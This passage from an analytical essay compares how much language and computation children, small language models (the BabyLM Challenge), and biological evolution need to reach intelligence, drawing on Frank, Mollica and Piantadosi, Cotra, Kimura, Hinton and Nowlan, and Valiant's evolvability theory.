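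A total also treats every word as equally useful, and Frank has evidence that they aren't. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. If each hearing of a word contributed the same amount, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand, although the rate of speech around children stays roughly constant.

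A toddler may thus hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank can't tell from these data whether this change comes from brain maturation or from the child's growing knowledge of language, and the reports may partly reflect older children's greater readiness to talk. Either way, the preschooler has already heard tens of millions of words, so learning a new one from a few examples is poor evidence of how little experience a learner needs when it starts from nothing.

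### Sounds, pictures and bytes

Children receive words as speech rather than text. Räsänen (2026) emphasises in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* that nothing in speech repeats in exactly the same way. A vowel changes with the sounds around it, a father sounds different from a mother, and household noise covers them both. Infants have to find the sounds, the words and the meanings in this signal, and each task depends on the others. A model trained on text starts with the sounds already sorted into letters, but a child hears tone of voice and can often see what people are talking about.

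Someone who doubts that children learn from little can therefore object that words are the wrong unit. The child's eyes and ears take in a continuous stream, and if one measures the stream in bytes, the comparison with language models comes out the other way. Suppose that a child is awake for 12 hours a day until the age of five, and that a microphone and a small colour camera record everything:

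| Record | Assumptions | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of speech to the child | 34 million words, 6 characters each | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Sound | 16,000 two-byte samples a second | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Uncompressed video | 640 × 480 pixels, 3 bytes each, 30 frames a second | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| A language model's training text | a trillion words, 6 characters each | 6 × 10¹² |

The video is about 360 times larger than the trillion words of text, so by this measure the child has more data than the model. But the figure depends mostly on the camera. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction would quadruple the bytes without giving the child anything new to learn from. An hour facing a blank wall produces as many raw bytes as an hour in a playground. Successive frames are nearly identical, so ordinary compression can shrink a video enormously with little visible change. The same is true of sound, where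 the recording is about 12,000 times larger than the transcript. Some of the extra material is useful, such as the speaker's tone and identity, but much of it is silence, traffic and refrigerator hum.

Measuring how much of children's experience is useful would require knowing what they look at and what they retain. Researchers have started to collect suitable recordings with cameras on children's heads. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes one such collection, BabyView, as the largest of its kind, though it covers only English and a small, selected group of families. A head camera records what is in front of the child, who may be attending to only a small part of it.

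### Learning without sight or hearing

People blind from birth provide a more direct test of whether vision explains children's success with language. In DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, Elika Bergelson, who led the study of 1,001 children, says that blind adults' language skills are "largely indistinguishable" from those of sighted people. She finds this puzzling because many theories of early learning assume that children see other people referring to things.

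If Bergelson is right, a child can learn a language without any of the 2.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes of video. The objection that children have more data than language models then fails for language, if the extra data is meant to be visual. It might still hold for other parts of cognition, such as recognising objects or finding one's way by landmarks. Her remark is about adults, so blind children could still take longer to learn language or need more speech. Blind children also touch and move things, and talk with people who respond to them, so their success doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

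Hearing isn't necessary either. As *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes, people receive language in spoken or signed form, and a deaf child with signing parents can learn a full language by sight. A deaf child whose family only speaks gets just as much visual input, measured in bytes, but very little of it contains language. A child seems to need regular access to people using a language in a form the child can perceive.

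### Whether the words are enough

The sample bound from learning theory offers a rough way to judge whether children hear enough language. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an English speaker learns 697 bits of syntax. About 49,000 labelled examples are enough to pick out a correct rule among 2⁶⁹⁷ candidates, with an error of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence. Even the 1.6 million words that a Tsimane' child might hear directly would make about 400,000 utterances of four words each. So if the estimate of 697 bits is right, children across the whole range hear enough sentences. The estimate is far from certain, however, because it leaves out the discovery of phrase structure. The bound also assumes labelled examples, while the sentences children hear come without labels that mark other sentences as ungrammatical.

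Vocabulary is a harder case. By the same formula, learning all 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi attribute to an English speaker would take about 870 million examples, many more than anyone hears in childhood. But the formula assumes that each example has a yes-or-no label, which provides at most one bit, and a word can carry more. When Frank trained models on speech to children, his fitted curve implied that about 4.2 bits of uncertainty per common word would remain however much data a model received. At that rate, the low case of 22 million words by the age of 18 would carry about 90 million bits, seven times as many as the speaker has to learn. This is an upper limit, because most of those bits reflect what people chose to say and teach the child nothing about English. On these estimates, even the low case could contain the information a speaker has to learn.

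These counts don't measure how much computation it takes to extract that information. A child who hears 10 million utterances in five years hears as many in two days as the number of examples needed for the noisy parity problem, yet there is no known way to solve that problem in feasible time.

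## What models learn from a child's share of data

Researchers can test whether a child's share of language is enough for a learner without a child's brain by training a neural network on about as many words as a child hears. If the network learns the language, the data contained enough information, the network's prior was sufficient, and the computation was feasible, because a computer carried it out. Failure is harder to interpret. It may mean that no learner without human priors could succeed on so little data, but a different artificial prior might have worked, or the training procedure may have missed rules that the network could have represented.

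*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two nativist claims that bear on such experiments. The first is that no amount of language is enough for a learner without built-in grammar, and the second is that the language children actually receive is not enough. Large language models challenge the first claim but have little bearing on the second, because they train on far more language than a child receives, as Warstadt and Bowman (2022) point out in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*.

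A model trained on only as much data as a child receives is a better test, but its success would show only that learning from that much data is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* explains that children might still learn in some other way, and that the result is weaker evidence if the model has another advantage over a child.

### The BabyLM Challenge

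Since 2023, a group of researchers has run the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best possible language model on a fixed number of words. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the report on the first round, treats 100 million words as a generous estimate of what a child hears by the age of 12. Ten million words corresponds to the first two to five years.

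The organisers also supplied a collection of text that only loosely resembled what a child hears. Speech to children made up 5 per cent of it in 2023, film subtitles 31 per cent and Wikipedia a quarter. By 2025 the share from the CHILDES archive had risen to 29 per cent.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", but only one is acceptable. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The winners of the first two rounds came close to much larger models:

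| Model | Training text | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, 2023 | 10 million words | 63 |
| Best baseline, 2023 | 100 million words | 75 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 80 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million words | 85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84 |

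A token is a word or part of a word, so Llama 2 was trained on roughly 20,000 times as much text as the 100-million-word models, but it scored no better. Individual people score a little under 90 per cent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, think 96 per cent may be a fairer standard because it is the combined score of the 20 people tested, each of whom judged only 335 pairs.

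Warstadt and colleagues expected small models to reach human level within a few years. Bazin and colleagues reviewed the results in September 2026 and found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer still did not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax.

### Reading the same words again

The budget counts each word once, however many times the model reads it. In 2023 the winning team trained on the 100 million words more than 450 times, or over 45 billion words in total, and on the 10 million words more than 2,000 times, or over 20 billion. The organisers had pointed out that people also replay their memories, but conceded that hundreds of passes are not a plausible model of how a child learns.

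The 2025 BabyLM challenge capped the total number of words a model could read in training, including repeats, at ten times its word budget. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*) retrained the previous winner, GPT-BERT, under this rule. In the 100-million-word track, its best version averaged 63.0 across the language tests, ahead of the winning new entry at 58.4. In the smaller track, the winning entry beat GPT-BERT 58.3 to 57.3. These averages cover several tests, so they can't be compared with the BLiMP scores above. On BLiMP alone, some of the 2025 models scored close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

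Repeated passes matter less for the existence argument than for claims about how children learn. Rereading a sentence provides no new evidence about the language, so repeated passes increase the computation but not the amount of data needed. The retrained GPT-BERT had about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens. Its training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a millionth of Carlsmith's central figure for a brain's first 32 years. A network can therefore learn a good deal of English grammar from a child's share of words with very little computation.

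More computation might not have closed the remaining gap. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules limit words and passes but not the number of operations. In the two main tracks in 2025, the entries that used more computation did not reliably score higher.

### Where the small models fail

BLiMP mostly covers patterns that appear in any large sample of English, and small models do much worse on the rarer constructions that nativists cite. GPT-2, a standard network, scored 65 per cent on Yang and colleagues' tests of these constructions after training on 10 million words. It scored near chance on yes-or-no questions, and training on 50 million words did not improve that score.

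Bazin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained two kinds of network on about 10 million words from CHILDES alone, then had them turn statements into questions. The networks failed to follow the main-clause rule that children follow. They also scored barely above chance on sentences like "Which letter did Ann burn without opening?", in which one phrase is the object of two verbs.

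These models do not clearly learn more from speech to children than from other text. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score when trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES as when trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that networks and children must work differently, because a good model of a child should be sensitive to child-like input. This inference is uncertain, because Tsimane' children learn their language although adults rarely speak to them, so children may not depend on such speech either. BLiMP might also miss whatever benefit it brings.

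Grammar scores are also a poor measure of understanding. The 2025 round included EWoK, a test of commonsense and conversational knowledge, and most models scored within a few points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Charpentier and colleagues also report a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising uncooperative answers, such as ones that give too little information.

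Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on the BabyLM budgets could not do this reliably, and they cite evidence that the mechanism behind it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The organisers therefore had to give each model extra training for some tests, whereas a four-year-old can learn a new game by being told its rules.

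The most accurate models do not seem to be the most human-like. One of the 2025 tests measured whether the words a model predicted poorly were also the words that slowed human readers. Another compared the order in which models and children learn words. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 8.4 on the combined measure of human-likeness, while another entry scored 31.5. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first round, in *Bigger is not always better*, that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means.

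### Learning words from a child's video

Text-only models are trained without the scenes that accompany speech. Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a network on video and speech recorded by a camera that a single child wore at intervals over about a year and a half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one part of the system turned images into lists of numbers and another did the same for language. Training made the two lists more similar when a word and an image had occurred together, so the list for "ball" ended up close to the lists for pictures of balls.

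The researchers then gave the system a word and several new images, only one of which matched, and took the image whose list was most similar to the word's as its answer. The system did about as well as CLIP, a leading image classifier trained on far more data. It had more trouble with things that vary a lot in appearance, such as toys.

The result shows that simple association can connect some words to objects using only part of one child's experience. This is a narrow result, because matching a noun to a picture is a small part of knowing a language, and nobody yet knows how far the method extends to more abstract knowledge. The child had also chosen where to look and what to pick up, so the recording already reflected a human learner's behaviour.

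Images have not helped models learn grammar so far. BabyLM has a track in which half the words come with images. According to Charpentier and colleagues, no entry on this track beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, compared with 49.7 for the organisers' best model. One team found that training on images made its model worse at text-only grammar tests. But the images came with written captions instead of conversation, and entrants had to use image data the organisers had already processed, which may have limited their models' performance.

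### Bowers's argument from data hunger

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks networks need so much data because they lack the innate biases that guide children. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, he responds to studies in which networks learned syntax or the names of objects from roughly as much data as a child gets. He argues that the networks' training and resources differ too much from a child's for such studies to be evidence against innate knowledge of language.

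Bowers adds three differences between people and networks. Children who hear only a degraded language create a well-structured one, which networks don't do. People learn language best during a critical period early in life, while networks have no such period unless researchers build in a suitable bias. Networks also learn languages that people supposedly can't.

The amount of data large models train on is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn much more than grammar from it, and the BabyLM results show that models can learn most of BLiMP from far less. The remaining failures do suggest that the networks lack something, which could be knowledge of grammar but could equally be a better general learning rule, an interest in other people, or the chance to act and get a reply.

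The opposite view is that a learner with weak, general priors can learn a lot from rich input. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* supports this view with an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every example of one construction from a model's training text. The model still learned the construction by generalising from related ones, and it did better when the related examples were more varied. A child who never hears a certain kind of sentence might work it out the same way.

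Training can also give a network new biases. In one BabyLM test, researchers teach a model to sort sentences using examples that fit both a superficial rule, such as "contains the word *the*", and a grammatical one, such as "contains an adjective". They then test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers. On a scale from −1 (always the superficial rule) to 1 (always the grammatical one), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words, and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Earlier work had suggested that a preference for grammatical rules takes more than a billion words to emerge. However, Bazin and colleagues report that most entries in the 2023 round still favoured superficial rules.

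If a missing prior is the problem, supplying one should reduce the need for data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, transferred the biases of a Bayesian model into a neural network. The network could then learn artificial languages from a few examples, and it handled some features of English, including recursion, better than an ordinary network. Bowers replies that the network did not need much less English than an ordinary one. McCoy and Griffiths may have chosen the wrong prior, so this result doesn't settle whether a better one would help.

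### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky and others hold that people can't naturally learn certain "impossible" languages, such as ones whose rules depend on counting words and ignore phrases. If networks learn these as easily as English, they don't share the human bias. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by altering English text in various ways and training GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version. The networks learned ordinary English faster than the altered versions, and some linguists took this to mean that networks and human languages fit each other well.

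In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that only two of the altered languages were much harder than English. One put the words in random order, so it had no word order to learn. The other used a different fixed scrambled order for each sentence length. Several others, which had simple but unnatural rules, were almost as easy as English. Bowers and Mitchell report that in later studies, networks also learned reversed or partly reversed languages without difficulty.

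The results fit a general preference for simplicity, like that of Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner. A five-word sentence has 120 possible orders, so specifying one takes about 7 bits. Specifying a separate order for each sentence length up to 20 words takes about 520 bits, whereas reversing every sentence takes only one short rule. A learner with no specifically human bias would therefore also find the scrambled language hard and the reversed one easy. In a 2025 reply to Kallini and colleagues, the linguist Tim Hunter objects that they did not compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases within phrases that nativists care about most.

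So there is little evidence here that networks share a specifically human bias. But the ease with which they learn reversed languages can't explain why they need so much data. If a learner considers a reversed version of every candidate language, the number of candidates doubles. By the sample bound from learning theory, this adds only 100 × ln 2, or about 69, to the number of examples sufficient for an error of 1 per cent. Lacking a bias makes learning much harder only if the bias would have excluded an enormous number of candidates or made the right one easier to find.

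The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that for empiricists to refute nativism with a network, it must have no innate bias towards human language, but to be a good model of people, it should learn human languages more easily than impossible ones. A network can meet both conditions only if its preference for human languages comes from something general, such as a preference for simplicity.

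### Priors supplied by researchers

Designers still shape networks that start with random weights. Researchers built the transformer to process language, and its attention mechanism links words that are far apart, which could bias it toward some kinds of grammar. Researchers then tune the design. Entrants submitted 162 models in 2023, many after long searches for good settings. The organisers kept some tests secret until two weeks before the results were due so that teams couldn't fit their models to all of them.

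Choosing among finished models adds little information by itself. Picking the best of 162 models by test score can convey at most log₂ 162, or about 7, bits of information about the tests. If each team had tried a thousand versions, the total would be about 17 bits, far fewer than the 697 bits of syntax that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate a speaker learns. But these figures leave out what designers already knew about language and about which networks had worked before.

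All the training text in the first three rounds was English, so some of the tuning may suit English in particular. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announce a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) covers a separate competition. A design that works equally well in unrelated languages would be harder to dismiss as tuned to one of them. It would still be the product of people who could already speak and could check a model's sentences against their own judgement, whereas evolution produced the first speakers without that help.

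## How much searching evolution could afford

Evolution had no designers, but it had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so it might have found the human brain by brute force, trying genomes until one worked. A sceptic could then agree that evolution succeeded without unusual luck and still object that no engineer will ever have that many attempts.

### Trying every genome

Biologists estimate that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. If each had a different genome and so counted as a separate trial, that would be enough to try every string of 130 bits once, since 2¹³⁰ is about 1.4 × 10³⁹. A letter of DNA carries two bits, so life could have tried every sequence of 65 letters. Many genes are more than a thousand letters long, and the human genome has about three billion.

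A better count of cells would hardly change the figure of 130 bits, because doubling the number of trials adds only one bit. A billion planets like the Earth would add 30 bits. The figure is generous, because most cells have nearly the same genome as the cell they came from, and all the cells in an animal's body amount to roughly one trial. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed, which is enough for 100 to 133 bits. Baum used it to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

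Many different genomes might produce a human-like mind, so evolution didn't need to find a particular one. If one random genome in a million did, about a million trials would be enough. Trying genomes at random fails only if the share of suitable ones is much smaller than one in 10⁴⁰. Nobody has measured that share, but it is almost certainly far smaller than that, because random DNA doesn't even produce a living cell.

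This gives a rough scale for Guerzhoy's phrase "exponentially unlikely". A planet like the Earth can expect to hit a target by blind trial if each trial has a one in 2ⁿ chance, where n is no more than about 130. Many of the search spaces in the hardness proofs are well beyond this limit. Rich and colleagues counted 2.9 × 10¹⁹⁸ simple toolboxes for one small environment, and 10⁴⁰ trials would cover fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁸ of them.

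### The computation in nervous systems

Each trial in evolution's search can be a whole life, during which a nervous system performs a great many operations. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the total number of operations performed by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. The estimate is part of a forecast of how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, though Cotra doubts that evolution is the best guide to that amount.

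Animals split off from other complex organisms about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds, though 2 × 10¹⁶ is closer. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. If each nervous system performed 10,000 FLOP per second, the total is

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

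This is 10¹⁷ times Carlsmith's central figure for the first 32 years of a human brain, and about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computation used to train Grok 4. Even that much computation wouldn't make brute-force search possible. If each of those animals had lived for only a week, there would have been about 3 × 10³¹ of them over 600 million years, which is only enough to try every 104-bit string, one per animal.

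Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. They assume that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its behaviour matters. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical activity realistically, needs 1.2 million, and a more detailed model could need up to 10,000 times as much as that. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could need as little as a thousandth of the computation of the simple one.

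Shulman and Bostrom ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of this in a single year, and they give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The low end seems to be a slip, because their cheapest model would need 10³⁴. Multiplying their neuron figures by a billion years gives totals that one can compare with Cotra's:

| Estimate | All nervous systems (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
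|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10²⁵ | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley | 10³¹ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed | 10³⁵ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Even if evolution had tested a new genome with every operation in the bottom row, it could have exhaustively searched only the strings of 171 bits.

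The totals cover only nervous systems. An animal also needs a body and a world to act in, which nature provided but a simulation would have to compute. If a simulation used as much computation for these as for Cotra's nervous systems, each animal would get 10,000 operations a second for its body and surroundings combined. That might be enough for a very simple game, but not for a realistic patch of soil. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating the world down to its microphysics would be utterly infeasible. But they doubt that this is necessary, since an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might select for intelligence more efficiently than nature did.

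Cotra adds that her figure excludes anything before true neurons. For early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, calculate that living things today process more than 10²⁴ letters of DNA a second. At one FLOP per letter, this would add only about a tenth to Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP per second, but simulating the chemistry would take much more than one FLOP per letter.

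On the other hand, much of this activity did nothing to produce intelligence. Selection also had to keep improving immune systems to keep up with parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep appearing. Selection often works against larger brains, because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of this waste, but they can't say whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's total by 5 orders leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, or two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4, while reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the Fugaku supercomputer could do in a fraction of a second.

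These figures are therefore a poor guide to what an engineer would need. They describe the resources used by one process that worked, and a better-directed search might need far less. If no better search exists, the sceptic is right that evolution succeeded with resources that nobody can match. The existence argument would then hold only if one planet's resources count as feasible.

### How fast selection adds information

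Selection can get further than brute force because each generation starts from the successes of earlier ones. The geneticist Motoo Kimura measures this progress in bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defines a genome as containing n bits of information if the probability of it arising by chance is one in 2ⁿ.

Suppose one in 1,024 copies of a gene is a useful variant. Without selection, the variant would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually replacing all the others. If selection makes that replacement practically certain, it adds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information.

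Selection can do this only if individuals without the variant leave fewer offspring. While the variant spreads, the population is less fit than it would be if everyone already had it. Kimura calls this loss of fitness the substitutional load, Lₑ, and shows that the information gained per generation is proportional to it:

H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ.

He uses a load of 0.199, which corresponds to about 18 per cent fewer offspring, and obtains 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared, he estimates that selection added about 10⁸ bits. But the load is a theoretical value, not a measured one. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, derived it from the hypothesis that populations evolve to minimize their total loss of fitness.

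If the human and chimpanzee lineages separated six million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. At 0.29 bits per generation, selection has added about 70,000 bits to the human genome, or less than nine kilobytes. An English speaker learns about 180 times as much information about the language by age 18, by Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess.

Brute-force search over the same 240,000 generations would have achieved almost nothing. With 10,000 breeding individuals per generation, it would have had 2.4 billion trials, enough to test every string of 31 bits. At Kimura's rate, selection gained more than 2,000 times that many bits.

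Kimura's rate also limits how much grammar children could inherit if language evolved after the split. The 70,000 bits would have to cover every other change in the human body and brain as well. They could easily include the 697 bits of syntax that Mollica and Piantadosi think a child has to learn, but perhaps not a long list of specific rules.

### A much higher ceiling

Selection may have worked faster than Kimura estimated. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. Their definition of information compares evolution under selection with evolution by chance alone. If the same population evolved many times from the same start, selection would make some results more common than chance would. For genotypes, the information is

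D = Σ ψ(g) log₂(ψ(g)/φ(g)),

where ψ(g) is the probability of genotype g with selection, φ(g) is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all genotypes.

Without selection, each of the four possible letters at a position in DNA has a probability of 25 per cent. If selection always produces the same letter, D is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If selection only raises the favoured letter to 40 per cent and leaves the others at 20 per cent each, D is about 0.08 bits. About 26 independent positions like this hold as much information as one fixed letter. Hledík and colleagues find that selection uses differences in fitness most efficiently when it acts weakly on many positions, which is common for traits that depend on many genes.

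Their limit on the information gained in one generation is kNC. N is the number of individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the average cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population leaves twice as many offspring as the other half, C is about 0.08 bits. With 10,000 individuals and two parents each, selection could then add at most

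2 × 10,000 × 0.08 = 1,600 bits per generation.

Over 240,000 generations, the upper limit is nearly 400 million bits, thousands of times more than Kimura's rate gives. The real gain was probably much lower, because the calculation assumes that all differences in reproduction come from genes, and the limit includes information in the pattern of variation across the population, which no single genome contains. Still, 400 million bits is only about a fifteenth of the genome's capacity of six billion.

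Selection must also protect the information a genome already has. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the rate of copying errors in mammals at about one per hundred million letters per generation. If 300 million letters of a genome matter, each copy will contain about three harmful changes on average, and selection has to remove them as fast as they appear. The essay argues that animals long ago reached the limit of what selection can maintain, and that new adaptations have since replaced old ones. If so, Kimura's 10⁸ bits would include information that later generations lost.

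### Turning a plateau into a slope

Cumulative selection works best when a large problem divides into small ones. Suppose 100 million bits consist of five million 20-bit pieces, each useful on its own. Finding one piece by blind trial takes about a million attempts, so finding them all takes about 5 × 10¹², far fewer than the number of organisms that have lived. If nothing is useful until every piece is in place, the search takes about 2 to the power of 100 million attempts.

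*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates a small problem in which incomplete solutions are useless. An organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) wirings helps it reproduce. A population of 1,000 would need about a thousand generations to try a million genomes, and the right wiring wouldn't last, because mating with an ordinary partner would usually break it up. In the simulation, evolution without learning never solved the problem.

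Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each gene can make its connection present (1), absent (0) or a switch (?) that the organism sets during its life. In this example every connection should be present, so 1 is always right. The organism tries random settings of its switches and stops if it finds the right combination. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the simulation with 1,000 organisms that each get 1,000 tries. At the start, half the genes are switches and the rest are equally likely to be right or wrong. The earlier an organism succeeds, the more likely it is to become a parent.

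An organism with even one wrong gene can't succeed. About three in the first 1,000 have none, and their chances depend on how many switches they must set:

| Switches left | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | almost certain |
| 0 | 1 | certain at birth |

Without learning, a genome with ten of its genes right is no fitter than one with none right. With learning, it has a 62 per cent chance of success if the other ten genes are switches, and each further correct gene makes success more likely or quicker. Selection can therefore favour partly correct genomes, instead of only a fully correct one. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, and it doesn't require parents to pass on what they learned.

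Houghton reports that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, leaving 55 per cent of the genes right and 45 per cent as switches. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little selection pressure to fix the last few connections, because learning finds them so quickly. But an organism with nine switches needs about 512 tries on average. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) follows many runs until all the organisms are identical, and shows that selection on individuals does not produce the best amount of learning.

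Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms is 20,000 births, far fewer than the million or so genomes a blind search would have to try. But those organisms could make up to 20 million learning attempts, more than it would take to try every wiring. Replacing births with learning attempts saves time and energy.

The model's result also depends on its small size. Selection can use the slope only after some organism has reached it. The population makes about a million attempts per generation, roughly the number of possible wirings, so an early success is likely. With 40 connections, the first success would take about a million generations, and with 100 connections more than 10²⁴. Learning by random guessing therefore doesn't make an exponentially large search tractable.

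Hinton and Nowlan expect better learning methods to strengthen the effect, since most real tasks give a learner clues about how to improve. They also point out that an organism must be able to recognise success before it can learn this way, so this ability has to evolve first.

Other kinds of behaviour can also produce a slope. In Houghton's simulation, no organism learns, but organisms in groups of four benefit if the group has all 20 useful genes among its members. The average number of these genes per organism quickly rises from six to 16, whereas the same population without groups never finds the combination.

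If children's learning helped evolution in this way, the two versions of the existence argument are less separate than they appear. Hinton and Nowlan note that evolution's success is good reason to think its search space is well structured, but that the space might have been harder to search without learning.

### Easy steps and rare leaps

Brute force can find only about 130 bits, while Kimura attributes around 10⁸ bits to selection, so evolution must have gained nearly all of them through steps that were easy enough to find and useful enough to keep. This favours the possibility that Guerzhoy's dilemma leaves out, that P ≠ NP but the instance evolution faced on Earth was easy.

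An estimate of the total information doesn't show that every step was easy. If human-level thought needed one leap of 300 bits that was useless until complete, a planet's chance of making it would be about one in 2¹⁷⁰, or one in 10⁵¹, even with 2¹³⁰ attempts. The estimate couldn't reveal such a leap, because 300 bits is a negligible part of 10⁸ bits. Human existence couldn't rule it out either, because observers would exist only on planets where the leap had happened. Evidence against it has to come from intermediate stages that each helped the organisms that had them.

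## What mutation and selection can learn efficiently

Whether useful intermediate stages exist depends on what has to evolve. In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant, the computer scientist who introduced the PAC model of learning, presents a mathematical theory that treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. He tries to determine which functions mutation and selection can reach in a polynomial number of generations, with populations of polynomial size and no extraordinary luck.

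### One generation

An organism in Valiant's model has a circuit that responds to its circumstances. The circumstances consist of n variables, each true or false. One variable might stand for whether a cell is making a particular protein. The ideal function f gives the best response to every combination of values, such as whether the cell should make some further protein. The genome encodes the organism's current function, r, whose performance is

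Perf(r) = Pr[r(x) = f(x)] − Pr[r(x) ≠ f(x)],

where x is a random situation from the distribution D of situations that the organism meets. A perfect function scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

Each generation has four steps:

1. A mutation procedure produces variants of r. Their number can grow only polynomially with n, because populations are finite.
2. Each variant meets a random sample of situations. It gains a point for every right response and loses one for every wrong response, and its average score is an estimate of its performance.
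3. A variant counts as beneficial if its estimate exceeds that of r by at least a tolerance t. It counts as neutral if the two estimates are within t of each other, so r itself is always neutral.
4. One of the beneficial variants replaces r. If there are none, a neutral one does. The choice is random, and mutations that arise more often are more likely to win.

Selection depends only on a variant's total score, so nothing records which situations the variant got wrong. A class of functions is evolvable over D if one mutation procedure works for every ideal function in the class. From any starting function, and for any ε above 0, the procedure must reach a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. The numbers of generations, variants and sampled situations must all be polynomial in n and 1/ε. Because the procedure must work from any starting function, evolution can continue from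 its current function when the target changes.

### Adding, swapping and dropping

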